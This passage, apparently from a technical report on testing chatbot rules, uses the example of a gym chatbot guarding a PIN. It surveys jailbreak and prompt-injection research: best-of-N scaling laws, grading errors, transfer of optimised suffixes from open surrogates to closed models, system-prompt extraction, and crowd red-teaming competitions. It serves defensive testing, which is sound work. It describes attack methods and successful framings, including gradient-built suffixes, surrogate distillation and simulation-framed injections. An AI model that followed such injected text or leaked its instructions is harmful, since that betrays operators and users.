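Schaeffer and colleagues also proved more generally that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the distribution of $p$ has a similar power-law shape near zero. This explained an exception in the earlier data, where success against Llama 3 8B grew faster than any power law. The attack had broken every request within the available attempts, so the model had no group of extremely hard requests to slow the average down.

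### Predicting a long attack from a short one

A tester who can afford 100 attempts per goal may want to know what 1,000 would achieve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a method for this called SABER. The tester makes $n$ attempts at each goal, counts the successes, and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that fit the counts best. Dividing the power law at $N$ attempts by the power law at $n$ removes the constant at the front, which leaves

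$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose many chatbots each hold a PIN, 100 attempts per chatbot reveal 20% of the PINs, and the fitted $\alpha$ is 0.4. For 1,000 attempts per chatbot, the formula gives the share revealed as $1-0.8\times0.1^{0.4}$, or about 68%.

Two simpler methods would give very different predictions. If the tester assumed that all the PINs were equally hard to get, the prediction would be 89%. If the tester used each PIN's observed success rate, the 80% of PINs with no successes would count as impossible to get, and the prediction could never exceed 20%. Feng and colleagues used the second method as their baseline.

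The 68% is itself probably too high. The power law is an approximation that becomes accurate only after enough attempts, and a success rate of just 20% after 100 attempts suggests that considerably more are needed. The full Beta formula, with the same $\alpha$ and with $\beta$ set to match the 20%, gives about 57%. Feng and colleagues provide a correction for such cases that gives the same answer. An operator with a fairly robust chatbot should use this correction.

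(A reader who goes to the paper may be confused by a remark that risk grows rapidly when $\alpha$ is small. The formula implies the opposite.)

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, again with HarmBench requests. They used 100 attempts per goal to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. The method's average error was 1.66 percentage points and its largest was about 6, while the baseline's average error was 12.04. They also estimated how many attempts an attack would need to succeed on 95% of the goals. For three combinations, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

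These are good results, but each of the 12 attacks reached at least 72% of its goals within 1,000 attempts. The experiments don't show how accurate the method is at the much lower success rates that the operator of a well-defended chatbot would hope for.

### How the better attack can change

Suppose one attack always gets the PIN from 30% of chatbots and never from the rest, while another has a 5% chance of getting it from any chatbot on each attempt. After one attempt, the first attack is six times as successful. The second overtakes it by the seventh attempt, and after 15 attempts it has succeeded against 54% of chatbots, compared with 30% for the first.

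Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse on the first attempt than attacks from a specially trained model but overtook them by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had reached 92.6% of the goals and the trained model 75.2%. A tester who made only one attempt per goal would have mistaken the trained model for the greater threat.

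Nguyen and colleagues saw a larger reversal when they changed how two attacks used their attempts. At first, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a fictional-scenario attack 64% to 32%. They then gave the fictional scenario five replies per goal instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, and the rewriting attack lost 16% to 66%. The rewriting attack had fewer starting points as well as fewer attempts, so the number of attempts alone may not explain the change.

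### The dispute over the shape of the curve

Researchers disagree about what happens after very many attempts. The power law depends on there being goals whose chance of success per attempt, $p$, is close to zero. If even the hardest goal had some minimum chance above zero on each attempt, the share of goals not yet reached would eventually decay exponentially.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that strong attacks create this situation. They propose that after $k$ attempts the unreached share is roughly

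$$C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

where $C$, $\nu$ and $\mu$ depend on the model and the attack. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and the power law remains. If the attack makes every request at least slightly vulnerable, $\mu$ is positive and the exponential part takes over. In their experiments, asking repeatedly without an attack gave a power law. Adding attack text that a program had optimised made success against Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, grow much faster, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to the power law.

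Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers a different explanation for the exponential part. Any test uses a limited number of requests. After enough attempts, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the hardest one, and the chance that every attempt at a single request fails decays exponentially. The curve would bend this way even if results on a larger set of requests would have kept following another law.

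Biroli tested this by making 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests and then recalculating the curve for random subsets. The model and the attack stayed the same, but the exponential decay began later in larger subsets, which is strong evidence that the size of the set matters. The Llama 3 8B result also fits this explanation, since that attack eventually succeeded on every request.

Biroli also disputes the power law. On these data, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, rather than staying constant. Biroli instead uses a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard goals than a Beta distribution. When Biroli used the first 100 attempts to predict the share of goals left after 10,000, the typical error was a factor of about 1.2. SABER's Beta distribution was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly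 2 on the other.

This doesn't settle the question for commercial chatbots. Biroli used open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and most of the attacks added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a customer can't do. Biroli also didn't repeat the optimised attacks that Halder and colleagues used, so their explanation could still be right for those attacks.

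The disagreement has little effect on short forecasts. On one of Biroli's two main models, the Beta and log-normal versions were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. It matters more to someone who tests 100 attempts to forecast the results of 10,000. If the exponent does keep rising, a fixed power law will make the chatbot look safer against a long attack than it is. Results from 2024 hint at this. Hughes and colleagues predicted the results of 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000 with an average error of only 4.6 percentage points, but their predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

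### Grading errors also accumulate

Each attempt gives the judge another chance to record a false success. If its false-positive rate is $f$ and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $k$ failed attempts is $1-(1-f)^k$. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that mislabels 1% of failed attempts as successes. After 50 attempts per goal, it would report success on 39.5% of goals even if no attack had worked.

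If the true success rate per attempt is 0.2%, as it was for OpenAI's workers against the monitored model, a judge that marks 1% of failed attempts as successes would record about five false successes for every real one. That error rate can be too high for repeated attempts even if it sounds acceptable for a test with one attempt per goal. OpenAI avoided most of this problem by checking replies with a program.

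Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much the choice of judge can affect the success rate. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open model, 100 times each without changing the wording. A judge that looked only for the usual phrases of refusal found at least one success for all 50 requests. A trained classifier found one for 80% of them, and a language model with detailed instructions found one for 50%. One of the researchers read the replies and informally estimated 42%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text without a refusal.

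Repetition had a real effect even so. With one reply per request, all three judges had recorded no successes at all against this model.

Biroli's human audit found even more errors by one judge. On one model, only 14% of the replies that judge marked as harmful were actually harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. Biroli's predictions held up with either judge, but the absolute success rates depended heavily on the judge.

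False positives can also make an attack look weaker. An automated attack usually stops at its first recorded success. If a person later rejects that success, the goal counts as unreached, even though the attack never used its remaining attempts. Hughes and colleagues, who reviewed every apparent success by hand, think this is why the curves for two of their models levelled off.

The gym's test is less prone to false positives, because a program can search each reply for the PIN, 4071. But if the chatbot answered every request with a random four-digit number, 1,000 attempts would have about a 10% chance of producing the PIN. The program would then record a leak, even though the attacker could not tell which number was right.

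### Attempt counts in system cards

Some developers now report how often attacks succeed over several attempts in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a 0.2% chance of success on one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. The figures come from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injections.

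This test uses a fixed set of attacks. Gray Swan took attacks from a public competition, and the benchmark's developers selected 1,130 that worked on many models. "Within 15 attempts" therefore means 15 attacks from this existing set.

Press reports give similar figures for older models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covered an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat reported a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface. The table compares the published figures with the simple formula, which assumes every attempt has the same chance of success.

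| Model | One attempt | Later result | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

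The observed figure is lower than the formula's in every row, as expected if some goals are much harder than others, though rounding could explain most of the difference for Opus 5. The tests differ, so the table can't show how much the models improved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. Even the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is imperfect, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have such safeguards.

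The Opus 5 card also reports tests that Anthropic calls adaptive. In one, an automated attacker optimised its attacks on 14 computer-use tasks, then made 200 attempts at each of them. With extended reasoning, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. All of the roughly 15 successes were on a single task, whereas the simple formula would predict successes on about nine.

The results were less concentrated in the coding test, where 0.56% of attempts succeeded and the attacker reached 13 of 40 goals. This attacker had optimised its methods against earlier models, so the test was less closely adapted to Opus 5. In a third test, which used a web browser and allowed ten attempts, the attacker succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios. It succeeded in none when Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards.

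Anthropic's earlier work on browser attacks allowed the attacker 100 attempts per environment but reported the success rate as a share of attacks, not of environments. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the coding test, adding a detector to Claude Mythos 5 reduced successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of goals the attacker reached rose from 8 to 11. With so few successes, that rise may well be due to chance.

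Anthropic later published a card for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic ran largely the same tests, but the prompt-injection results include a safeguard that can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8. These results therefore describe the product that customers use and are not directly comparable with the Opus 5 results for the model alone.

### What is known about operators' rules

None of these curves comes from a test of rules in a system prompt. The research on power laws used harmful requests, and the system cards cover instructions hidden in documents, web pages and other tool results. For operators' rules, the main evidence is still the averages from OpenAI's workers, which give only one point per model. Jain and colleagues published success rates for each round, but they ran only 15 rounds and used an attacker that learned as it went.

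The curves could well have a similar shape for operators' rules, since some rules are surely easier to break than others. But a power law describes how success grows across a large group of goals, and the gym has only one PIN and one chatbot. The chance of getting that PIN grows according to the simple formula, with a $p$ that the owner doesn't know. 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed if $p$ is 1%, but may achieve almost nothing if the chatbot is one of the robust ones.

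The owner can learn more about $p$ by having a tester make several hundred varied attempts at the PIN, each in a new conversation, and record which attempt first succeeds. If 300 attempts all fail, $p$ for that kind of attempt is probably below 1%. An attacker who made another 100 attempts of the same kind could still have up to a 63% chance of success.

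## Attacks developed on open models and used on closed ones

Anyone can download an open model and use it as a surrogate, a stand-in for the chatbot they want to attack. Nobody limits their attempts, bans them or keeps a log, and they send only the most promising messages to the gym's chatbot. The gym's log may show that a member got the PIN with their sixth message, without showing whether the same person had spent the weekend trying thousands of messages on a model at home.

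Practice of this kind can make a small number of attempts much more likely to succeed. Suppose an unpractised message has a 0.1% chance of revealing the PIN, and a message refined on a surrogate has a 5% chance. If an attacker sends ten messages, the gym's log has ten entries in both cases, but the chance that at least one message reveals the PIN is about 1% without practice and 40% with it.

The danger depends on transfer, which means that an attack developed on one model also works on another. The gym's chatbot may run on a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through its developer's service. The chatbot also has a system prompt that the attacker hasn't seen, and the attacker may want to reuse a message that worked on a different task. An attack can still work after one of these changes but fail after another.

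### How a program builds an attack string

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, an automatic attack that adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. A model that has begun to agree usually goes on to comply.

At each step, the program uses the gradient to pick promising replacement tokens, tries a batch of them and keeps the one that makes agreement most likely. The result usually looks like gibberish.

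To make a string that transfers, Zou and colleagues optimised it for several requests and several open models at once. The program looks for the string $s$ that minimises

$$\sum_{m}\sum_{j} -\log p_m(t_j \mid x_j, s)$$

where $x_j$ is a request, $t_j$ is the agreeing opening, and $p_m$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to that opening. A string that exploited a quirk of one model would do badly on the others, so the search favours weaknesses that the models share.

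Models could share weaknesses for several reasons. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) lists explanations from image research, including that different networks learn the same fragile patterns from their data and that their gradients point in similar directions. Language models could also share weaknesses when one is trained on another's outputs, as Vicuna, one of the surrogates in the 2023 study, was on ChatGPT's.

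### Strong transfer in 2023 and doubts in 2024

Zou and colleagues developed their strings on two open model families, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on five closed models with 388 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that each model complied with. In the last column, a request counts as complied with if any of four strings worked.

| Target | No string | One string | Any of four strings |
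|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

For most of these models, the provider would have seen no more than four attempts at each goal. (PaLM 2 gave eight answers to each attempt, which makes its figures look worse.)

Zou and colleagues thought the GPT models might be especially vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. That fits GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 was about as vulnerable as Claude 1, so it can't be the whole explanation. They also found that success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, probably because the string was becoming too specialised to the surrogates.

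In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the experiment on 13 open models with a stricter judge. They measured how much a string raised the share of harmful answers. The average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, even though they tested the strings on the same requests they had used to develop them. Strings made for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 didn't work on the 13-billion version, or vice versa.

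The resistant models had all gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only to imitate good answers, such as Vicuna, were much easier to break. An attacker who uses such a model as a surrogate may therefore be too confident that the attack will transfer.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They were reluctant to conclude much from closed models, since a developer may have blocked the published strings or put a filter in front of the model. Zou and colleagues had warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

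Attackers could also combine transfer with a search on the closed model itself. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) started from a prepared template, sometimes adapted it to the target, and then used the token probabilities the target returned to search for a string to add to the prompt. They reported success on every request against GPT-4o and many other models. They reported the same success rate on the Claude models, which didn't return token probabilities, using either a transferred attack or one that supplied the start of the model's answer. Different models were vulnerable to different templates, so what an attacker learned on one model was mostly useful as a starting point for attacking another.

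### Strings and readable attacks on agents

By 2026 much of the research had moved to agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a bank account. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG's optimised strings with TAP, in which one language model writes readable attacks and improves them using the target's replies. Both methods were used to try to make an agent take an action its user had not requested, across 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo. On Qwen3-4B, 45.2% of TAP's attacks succeeded, compared with 24.1% of GCG's.

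The attack strings worked about as well when Hofer and colleagues chose replacement tokens at random instead of by gradient, so access to the weights helped less than one might expect. The main benefit of an open model to attackers may be that they can make as many attempts as they like.

They then tried strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B on seven other models. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, did something similar with a small language model that learned to write suffixes. They developed each suffix on GPT-5-nano, a cheap closed model, using at most 260 queries. OpenAI could have logged those queries, but a company running one of the other targets would have seen only the finished attacks.

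Attacks written by people have also been tested this way. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in a public competition and ran them on 15 models. These attacks usually had to cause an unwanted action and hide it from the user. The table shows the share that succeeded when transferred between models.

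| Type of attack | Developed on | Used on | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings | Qwen3-4B | Three larger Qwen3 models | 22% to 36% |
| Optimised strings | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% |
| Optimised strings | Qwen3-4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% or 7.7% |
| Learned suffixes, one fixed goal | GPT-5-nano | GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% |
| Learned suffixes, one fixed goal | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% |
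| Learned suffixes, new tasks | GPT-5-nano | GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% |
| Learned suffixes, new tasks | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.8% |
| People's attacks | Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| People's attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Every other model | 44% to 81% |

The strings from Qwen3-4B worked fairly often on models in the same family and almost never on GPT-5 or Claude. (Gemini has two figures, one for strings made for a single task and one for strings made for many.) The readable attacks that beat Qwen3-4B would probably have done badly on GPT-5 too, because many of them claimed authority over the model, and Hofer and colleagues found that GPT-5 tends to ignore such claims. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 presented the unwanted action as part of the user's own task.

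The competition results show the same pattern. Attacks that beat a strong model usually work on weaker ones as well. An attack that beats a weak model may be quite simple, which puts an attacker whose only surrogate is a small open model at a disadvantage. However, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are based on only 44 attacks. Competitors could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may make transfer look easier than it is.

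The method's success on Gemini 2.5 Flash depended heavily on the task. It succeeded 1.7% of the time on 16 banking tasks with one fixed goal, and 55.8% of the time on eight pairs of tasks from banking, travel, office work and messaging. Eight pairs is a very small sample, and some of their goals may have been easy to achieve on Gemini. With the suffixes added, Gemini completed 6.7% of users' own tasks, down from 50.0%, so a real user would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

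An attack can also carry over to new tasks on one model but not on another. Hofer and colleagues developed general-purpose readable attacks on office, banking and messaging tasks, then tried them on travel tasks. The attacks worked nearly as well as before on Qwen3-4B but never worked on GPT-5.

### When the algorithm transfers and the string does not

An attacker can rerun the same search method on the new target. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents the code and results of more than 30 existing attack algorithms and told them to invent better ones. An agent wrote a new algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of compute, read the result, and repeated the process about 100 times.

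The agents practised on Qwen 2.5, Llama 2 and Gemma, three open models with 7 billion parameters each. The algorithm had to find a string of 15 tokens that made the model produce 10 randomly chosen tokens, a task unrelated to harmful requests. Because the target tokens were random, the algorithm could not use their meaning as a shortcut, so good results depended on a good search.

The researchers then ran the best algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, which had not been used in developing them. The goal was to make it print "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. The agents' best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm after automatic tuning. In a second experiment, the agents developed algorithms directly on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that screens messages for harmful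 content. The best got up to 80% of 40 new harmful requests past it, compared with 47.5% for the best existing algorithm.

Each algorithm built new strings using the target's own gradients, which a closed model doesn't provide, so these numbers don't measure transfer in the usual sense. The attacks also only had to make the model print one word, which is a modest goal. On a hard selection of AgentDojo tasks, where the attack had to make the model take a particular action, Chen and colleagues' method succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B 21.9% of the time.

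*Claudini* is a more direct warning to operators who run open models. If the gym's chatbot uses one, an attacker can download the same model and run the newest algorithm on it. The attacker then has to guess only the system prompt and any filters. The agents mostly recombined published ideas, so an attacker wouldn't need a research breakthrough to improve on the standard tools.

### What predicts transfer

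Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried to predict which attacks would transfer between models. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models, ten times each. They found that transfer depended on the attack's strength on its source model, measured by the average harmfulness of the ten replies, and on how similarly the source and target models represented ordinary text.

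To measure similarity, they gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the internal numbers each model computed for them. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, the similarity is

$$\frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

which is the share of all the neighbouring pairs that the models have in common. Strong attacks transferred well between every pair of very similar models. Between dissimilar models they sometimes transferred and sometimes didn't.

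An attacker can make a surrogate more similar to its target by training it on the target's answers. Angell and colleagues did this with three pairs of open models, using answers to 52,000 harmless requests. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, attacks developed on the surrogate worked better on the target after the training. The target's provider would see many requests, but none that looked like an attack. Because all the targets were open models, it remains uncertain how much this training would help against a closed one.

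Whether two models share weaknesses may depend less on their training data than on whether they come from the same training run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how often each of 150 models with 1 billion parameters failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, then correlated the results between models. Two models built from the same pretraining run (the long first stage of training) had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models pretrained on the same data in separate runs, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data also differed.

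The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on a model from another pretraining run in only 27% of pairs. But the old attacks still worked. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of the prompts that worked best on one model and found that they worked 93% as well on a model from another run with the same data, and 92% as well when the data also differed. An attacker with a varied collection of prompts would therefore have lost very little. These were small models with the same safety training, though, and the gap between the open model an attacker practices on and a leading closed model is far wider.

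These results suggest that an attacker's best surrogate is a model closely related to the target. A chatbot fine-tuned from a popular open model probably keeps most of that model's weaknesses, and anyone can access the original.

### From one system prompt to another

Most of this research concerns forbidden content or instructions hidden in documents. Forbidden content favours transfer because developers forbid many of the same things, so an attacker's surrogate model already refuses roughly what the target refuses. The surrogate doesn't have the gym's rule about the PIN, so the attacker has to add a similar rule and hope the attack still works when the target's rule is worded differently.

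Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) showed in *PLeak* that attacks developed on an open model can make closed applications reveal their hidden system prompts. They gave a surrogate model many made-up system prompts and searched for a message that would make it repeat whichever one it had. The search first targeted only the first few words of each prompt, then gradually extended to the rest. They then sent several of the resulting messages to each real application and combined the replies.

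They tried this on 50 applications on Poe, a platform that hosts chatbots, and recovered the exact system prompt of 68% of them, compared with 20% for handwritten messages and 18% for adapted jailbreak methods. The attack had to work on a different system prompt and usually on a different model. The gym's attacker could also use it, since the PIN is in the system prompt and a chatbot that repeats the whole prompt reveals the PIN.

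The 68% figure is probably too high for many of today's products. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, ran an older extraction attack on 150 system prompts of about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens. The attack recovered less from longer, more structured prompts, and less still when the service showed only the final answer. The gym's prompt is short, so it is among the easier ones to extract.

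An attacker who extracts most of a system prompt can also put it into a surrogate model and practise other attacks on something close to the real chatbot. Li and colleagues found that prompts recovered by their method were more useful in later attacks than those recovered by earlier methods, especially against agents.

An attacker can develop a message that extracts the gym's PIN without knowing the PIN, because it is already in the model's context and the message only has to make the model output it. But a model that agrees to the request may still give a made-up number, just as an agent may accept an instruction and then send the email to the wrong address. A string optimised only to make the model's reply open with agreement may therefore be less effective at extracting the PIN than at getting the model to comply with a harmful request.

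Rules that depend on an operator's own records are harder to imitate. Someone attacking the gym can write 20 plausible system prompts with different PINs in a few minutes, but someone who wants a refund that a shop's policy forbids would have to guess the policy, the tools and the order data. No study described here has measured how often attacks developed on an open model break rules of that kind on a closed one.

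### Allowing for offline search in a test

The gym's owner, unlike the attacker, can search for attacks on the real chatbot without limits. A tester should have a private copy with the real system prompt and filters, and no cap on attempts. Searching on that copy is usually a harder test than transferring attacks from other models. In the study by Hofer and colleagues, strings from small open models almost never worked on GPT-5, so a tester who relied on them would have thought it nearly immune. The researchers also searched on GPT-5 itself for general-purpose readable attacks, using a shared set of practice tasks. The attacks from four such searches reached the goal at least once in 30% of the combinations, although only 4.7% of the individual attempts succeeded. Searching separately for each combination reached the goal in only about 14% of them.

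Transferred attacks are still worth adding, because a search on an open model can use gradients and may find messages that a search through the chat window would miss. The tester should use several surrogates, including the chatbot's own base model if it is open, and give them invented system prompts that resemble the real one. The search should continue after the first success, because an attack that works every time on the surrogate is more likely to transfer than one that worked once. Keeping messages from different stages of the search is also sensible, because the last ones may fit the surrogate too closely.

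The report to the owner should give the number of trials in the offline search separately from the number of messages sent to the chatbot. "The PIN leaked within five messages, after 20,000 trials on a surrogate" describes a different risk from "the PIN leaked after 20,005 messages to the chatbot". The gym would almost certainly notice the second attack, but would have only five messages in which to notice the first.

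If the tester wrote the 300 failed messages without practice, their failure is also weak evidence that the system would resist a message refined on another model. The owner could ask the tester to spend a few days refining messages on surrogate models, then send the best 300. When the provider replaces the underlying model, the tester should repeat the test with a new search as well as the old messages, because the most effective attack on the new model may be one that hardly worked on the old one.

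## Many attackers who share techniques

The gym has one tester and 5,000 members. Each member may have only a small chance of getting the chatbot to reveal the PIN, but one of them may well succeed and tell the rest. The owner therefore needs to distinguish three quantities. Individual success is the chance that one attacker breaks the rule, collective success is the chance that at least one person in a group does, and copied success is the number of people who break it once a method is public.

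### Seventeen workers and one rule

Guo and colleagues usually had 17 paid workers attack each combination of a model and a task type, and the workers' success rate against the trained model was 11.7% per task. If each of the 17 has an 11.7% chance and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.117)^{17}\approx 88\%$$

If the workers all succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one breaks the rule is only 11.7%. About two workers succeed on average in both cases, so the average doesn't show whether some worker will nearly always break the rule or all of them will usually fail.

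Results are correlated when the attackers have something in common, most obviously the rule they are trying to break. Suppose each attacker has a 35.1% chance of breaking the same one of three rules, and nobody can break the other two. The average success rate is still 11.7%, but the chance that anyone breaks a randomly chosen rule is 33%.

Differences in skill can have the opposite effect. Suppose the 17 workers include two experts who each succeed 80% of the time, while the other 15 each succeed 2.6% of the time. The average is again 11.7%, but the chance that at least one worker succeeds is 97%.

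One way to compare such groups is to ask how many independent attackers of average ability would do as well. If $p$ is the average individual chance and $P$ is the collective chance, this effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Group of 17 workers, average success 11.7% | Chance that anyone succeeds | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and equally skilled | 88% | 17 |
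| All succeed or fail together | 11.7% | 1 |
| Only one rule in three is breakable | 33% | 3.3 |
| Two experts and 15 others | 97% | 29 |

The published average is compatible with very different distributions of successes across task types. With 17 workers on each of the 19 types, the 31 successes against the trained model could have come from as few as two types or from all of them.

A small group can also miss the experts, who matter most. If one person in 100 is an expert, a group of 17 has a 16% chance of including at least one, while the gym's 5,000 members would include about 50.

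### A bounty that discouraged sharing

The workers who succeeded on a combination split its bounty, which was usually $510. A lone winner who shared the technique with one colleague would get $255 if the colleague also succeeded, and if all 17 workers succeeded, each would get $30.

Guo and colleagues wanted to prevent sharing because it makes individuals look more able than they are. If one worker found an attack and the other 16 copied it, the log would show 17 successes but only one discovery. (The 500-person competition run by Nasr and colleagues gave people a different reason to keep quiet, since a rival could take the $200 prize for a challenge by finding a shorter attack.)

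This design measures individual ability well, but it leaves out much of what happens in public use. The gym's members have no bounty to protect, and one who beats the chatbot may enjoy showing the others how.

The effect of sharing depends on the rule. For the PIN, collective success matters most, since one leak is enough. Copied success matters more for a rule that limits the chatbot to giving each member one free guest pass a month. Anyone who wants a second pass has to use the trick themselves, and the gym gives away another pass each time it works.

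### Large public competitions

Gray Swan's month-long competition in spring 2025 is the largest source of evidence on how well attackers do as a group. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on its results, reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and participants found successful attacks on every model and for every forbidden behaviour.

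Some of the 44 scenarios in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) closely resemble the gym's. In one, an assistant can access the records of 100 patients, but its system prompt forbids it to reveal any except the current user's. Across all scenarios, attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and attacks hidden in outside data in 27.1%. A session can contain several attempts, which helps explain why these rates are higher than the 3.4% average. The models tested are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

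The prizes partly rewarded the total number of successes, so participants had a reason to reuse a good method wherever it worked. The 62,000 successes therefore came from a smaller number of distinct methods.

Participants contributed unevenly in a later Gray Swan competition. Dziemian and colleagues reported that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, but participants still broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios.

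The 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts, or roughly 4,800 each, while the other 414 averaged about 80. Successes were equally concentrated, so persistence may explain the leaders' results as much as skill does. For estimating collective success, the group's effective size was closer to 50 than to 464.

A few techniques also worked in many scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that had worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all written by one person, that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Successes against two of the models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply when participants discovered templates that worked widely.

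Four of the five largest groups each came from a single person, so they mostly show attackers reusing their own techniques. The fifth came from nine people, who may have copied one another or started from the same well-known idea. In a public forum, the other participants could have used the techniques from all five groups.

Gray Swan relaunched its competition platform, the Arena, in October 2026 with a contest offering $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, one of the sponsors, calls the contest the largest AI red-teaming challenge to date. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Arena's community has about 15,000 members, but that the number of people both able and willing to attack leading models has fallen. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, attributes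 the decline to the technical skill that attacks on agents now require.

The size of a crowd is therefore a poor guide to how well it attacks, and so are its members' qualifications. For example, the most successful attacker on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

### Six thousand emails without a leak

In a 2026 public challenge with a very different result, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent a secret file and an email address, then invited strangers to make it reveal the file's contents. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short set of written rules. Nobody succeeded in about 6,000 attempts, Willison (2026) reported in June in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*.

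| Event | Participants | Attempts per person | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent competition, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 900 | 3.4% |
| Competition with hidden instructions, late 2025 | 464 | About 585 | 3.2% |
| Email challenge, 2026 | About 2,000 | About 3 | 0% |

Luck can't explain the difference, because at the 0.5% success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 in the competition, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 leaks. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate for emails of this kind, if the attempts were independent and typical of what such senders would write.

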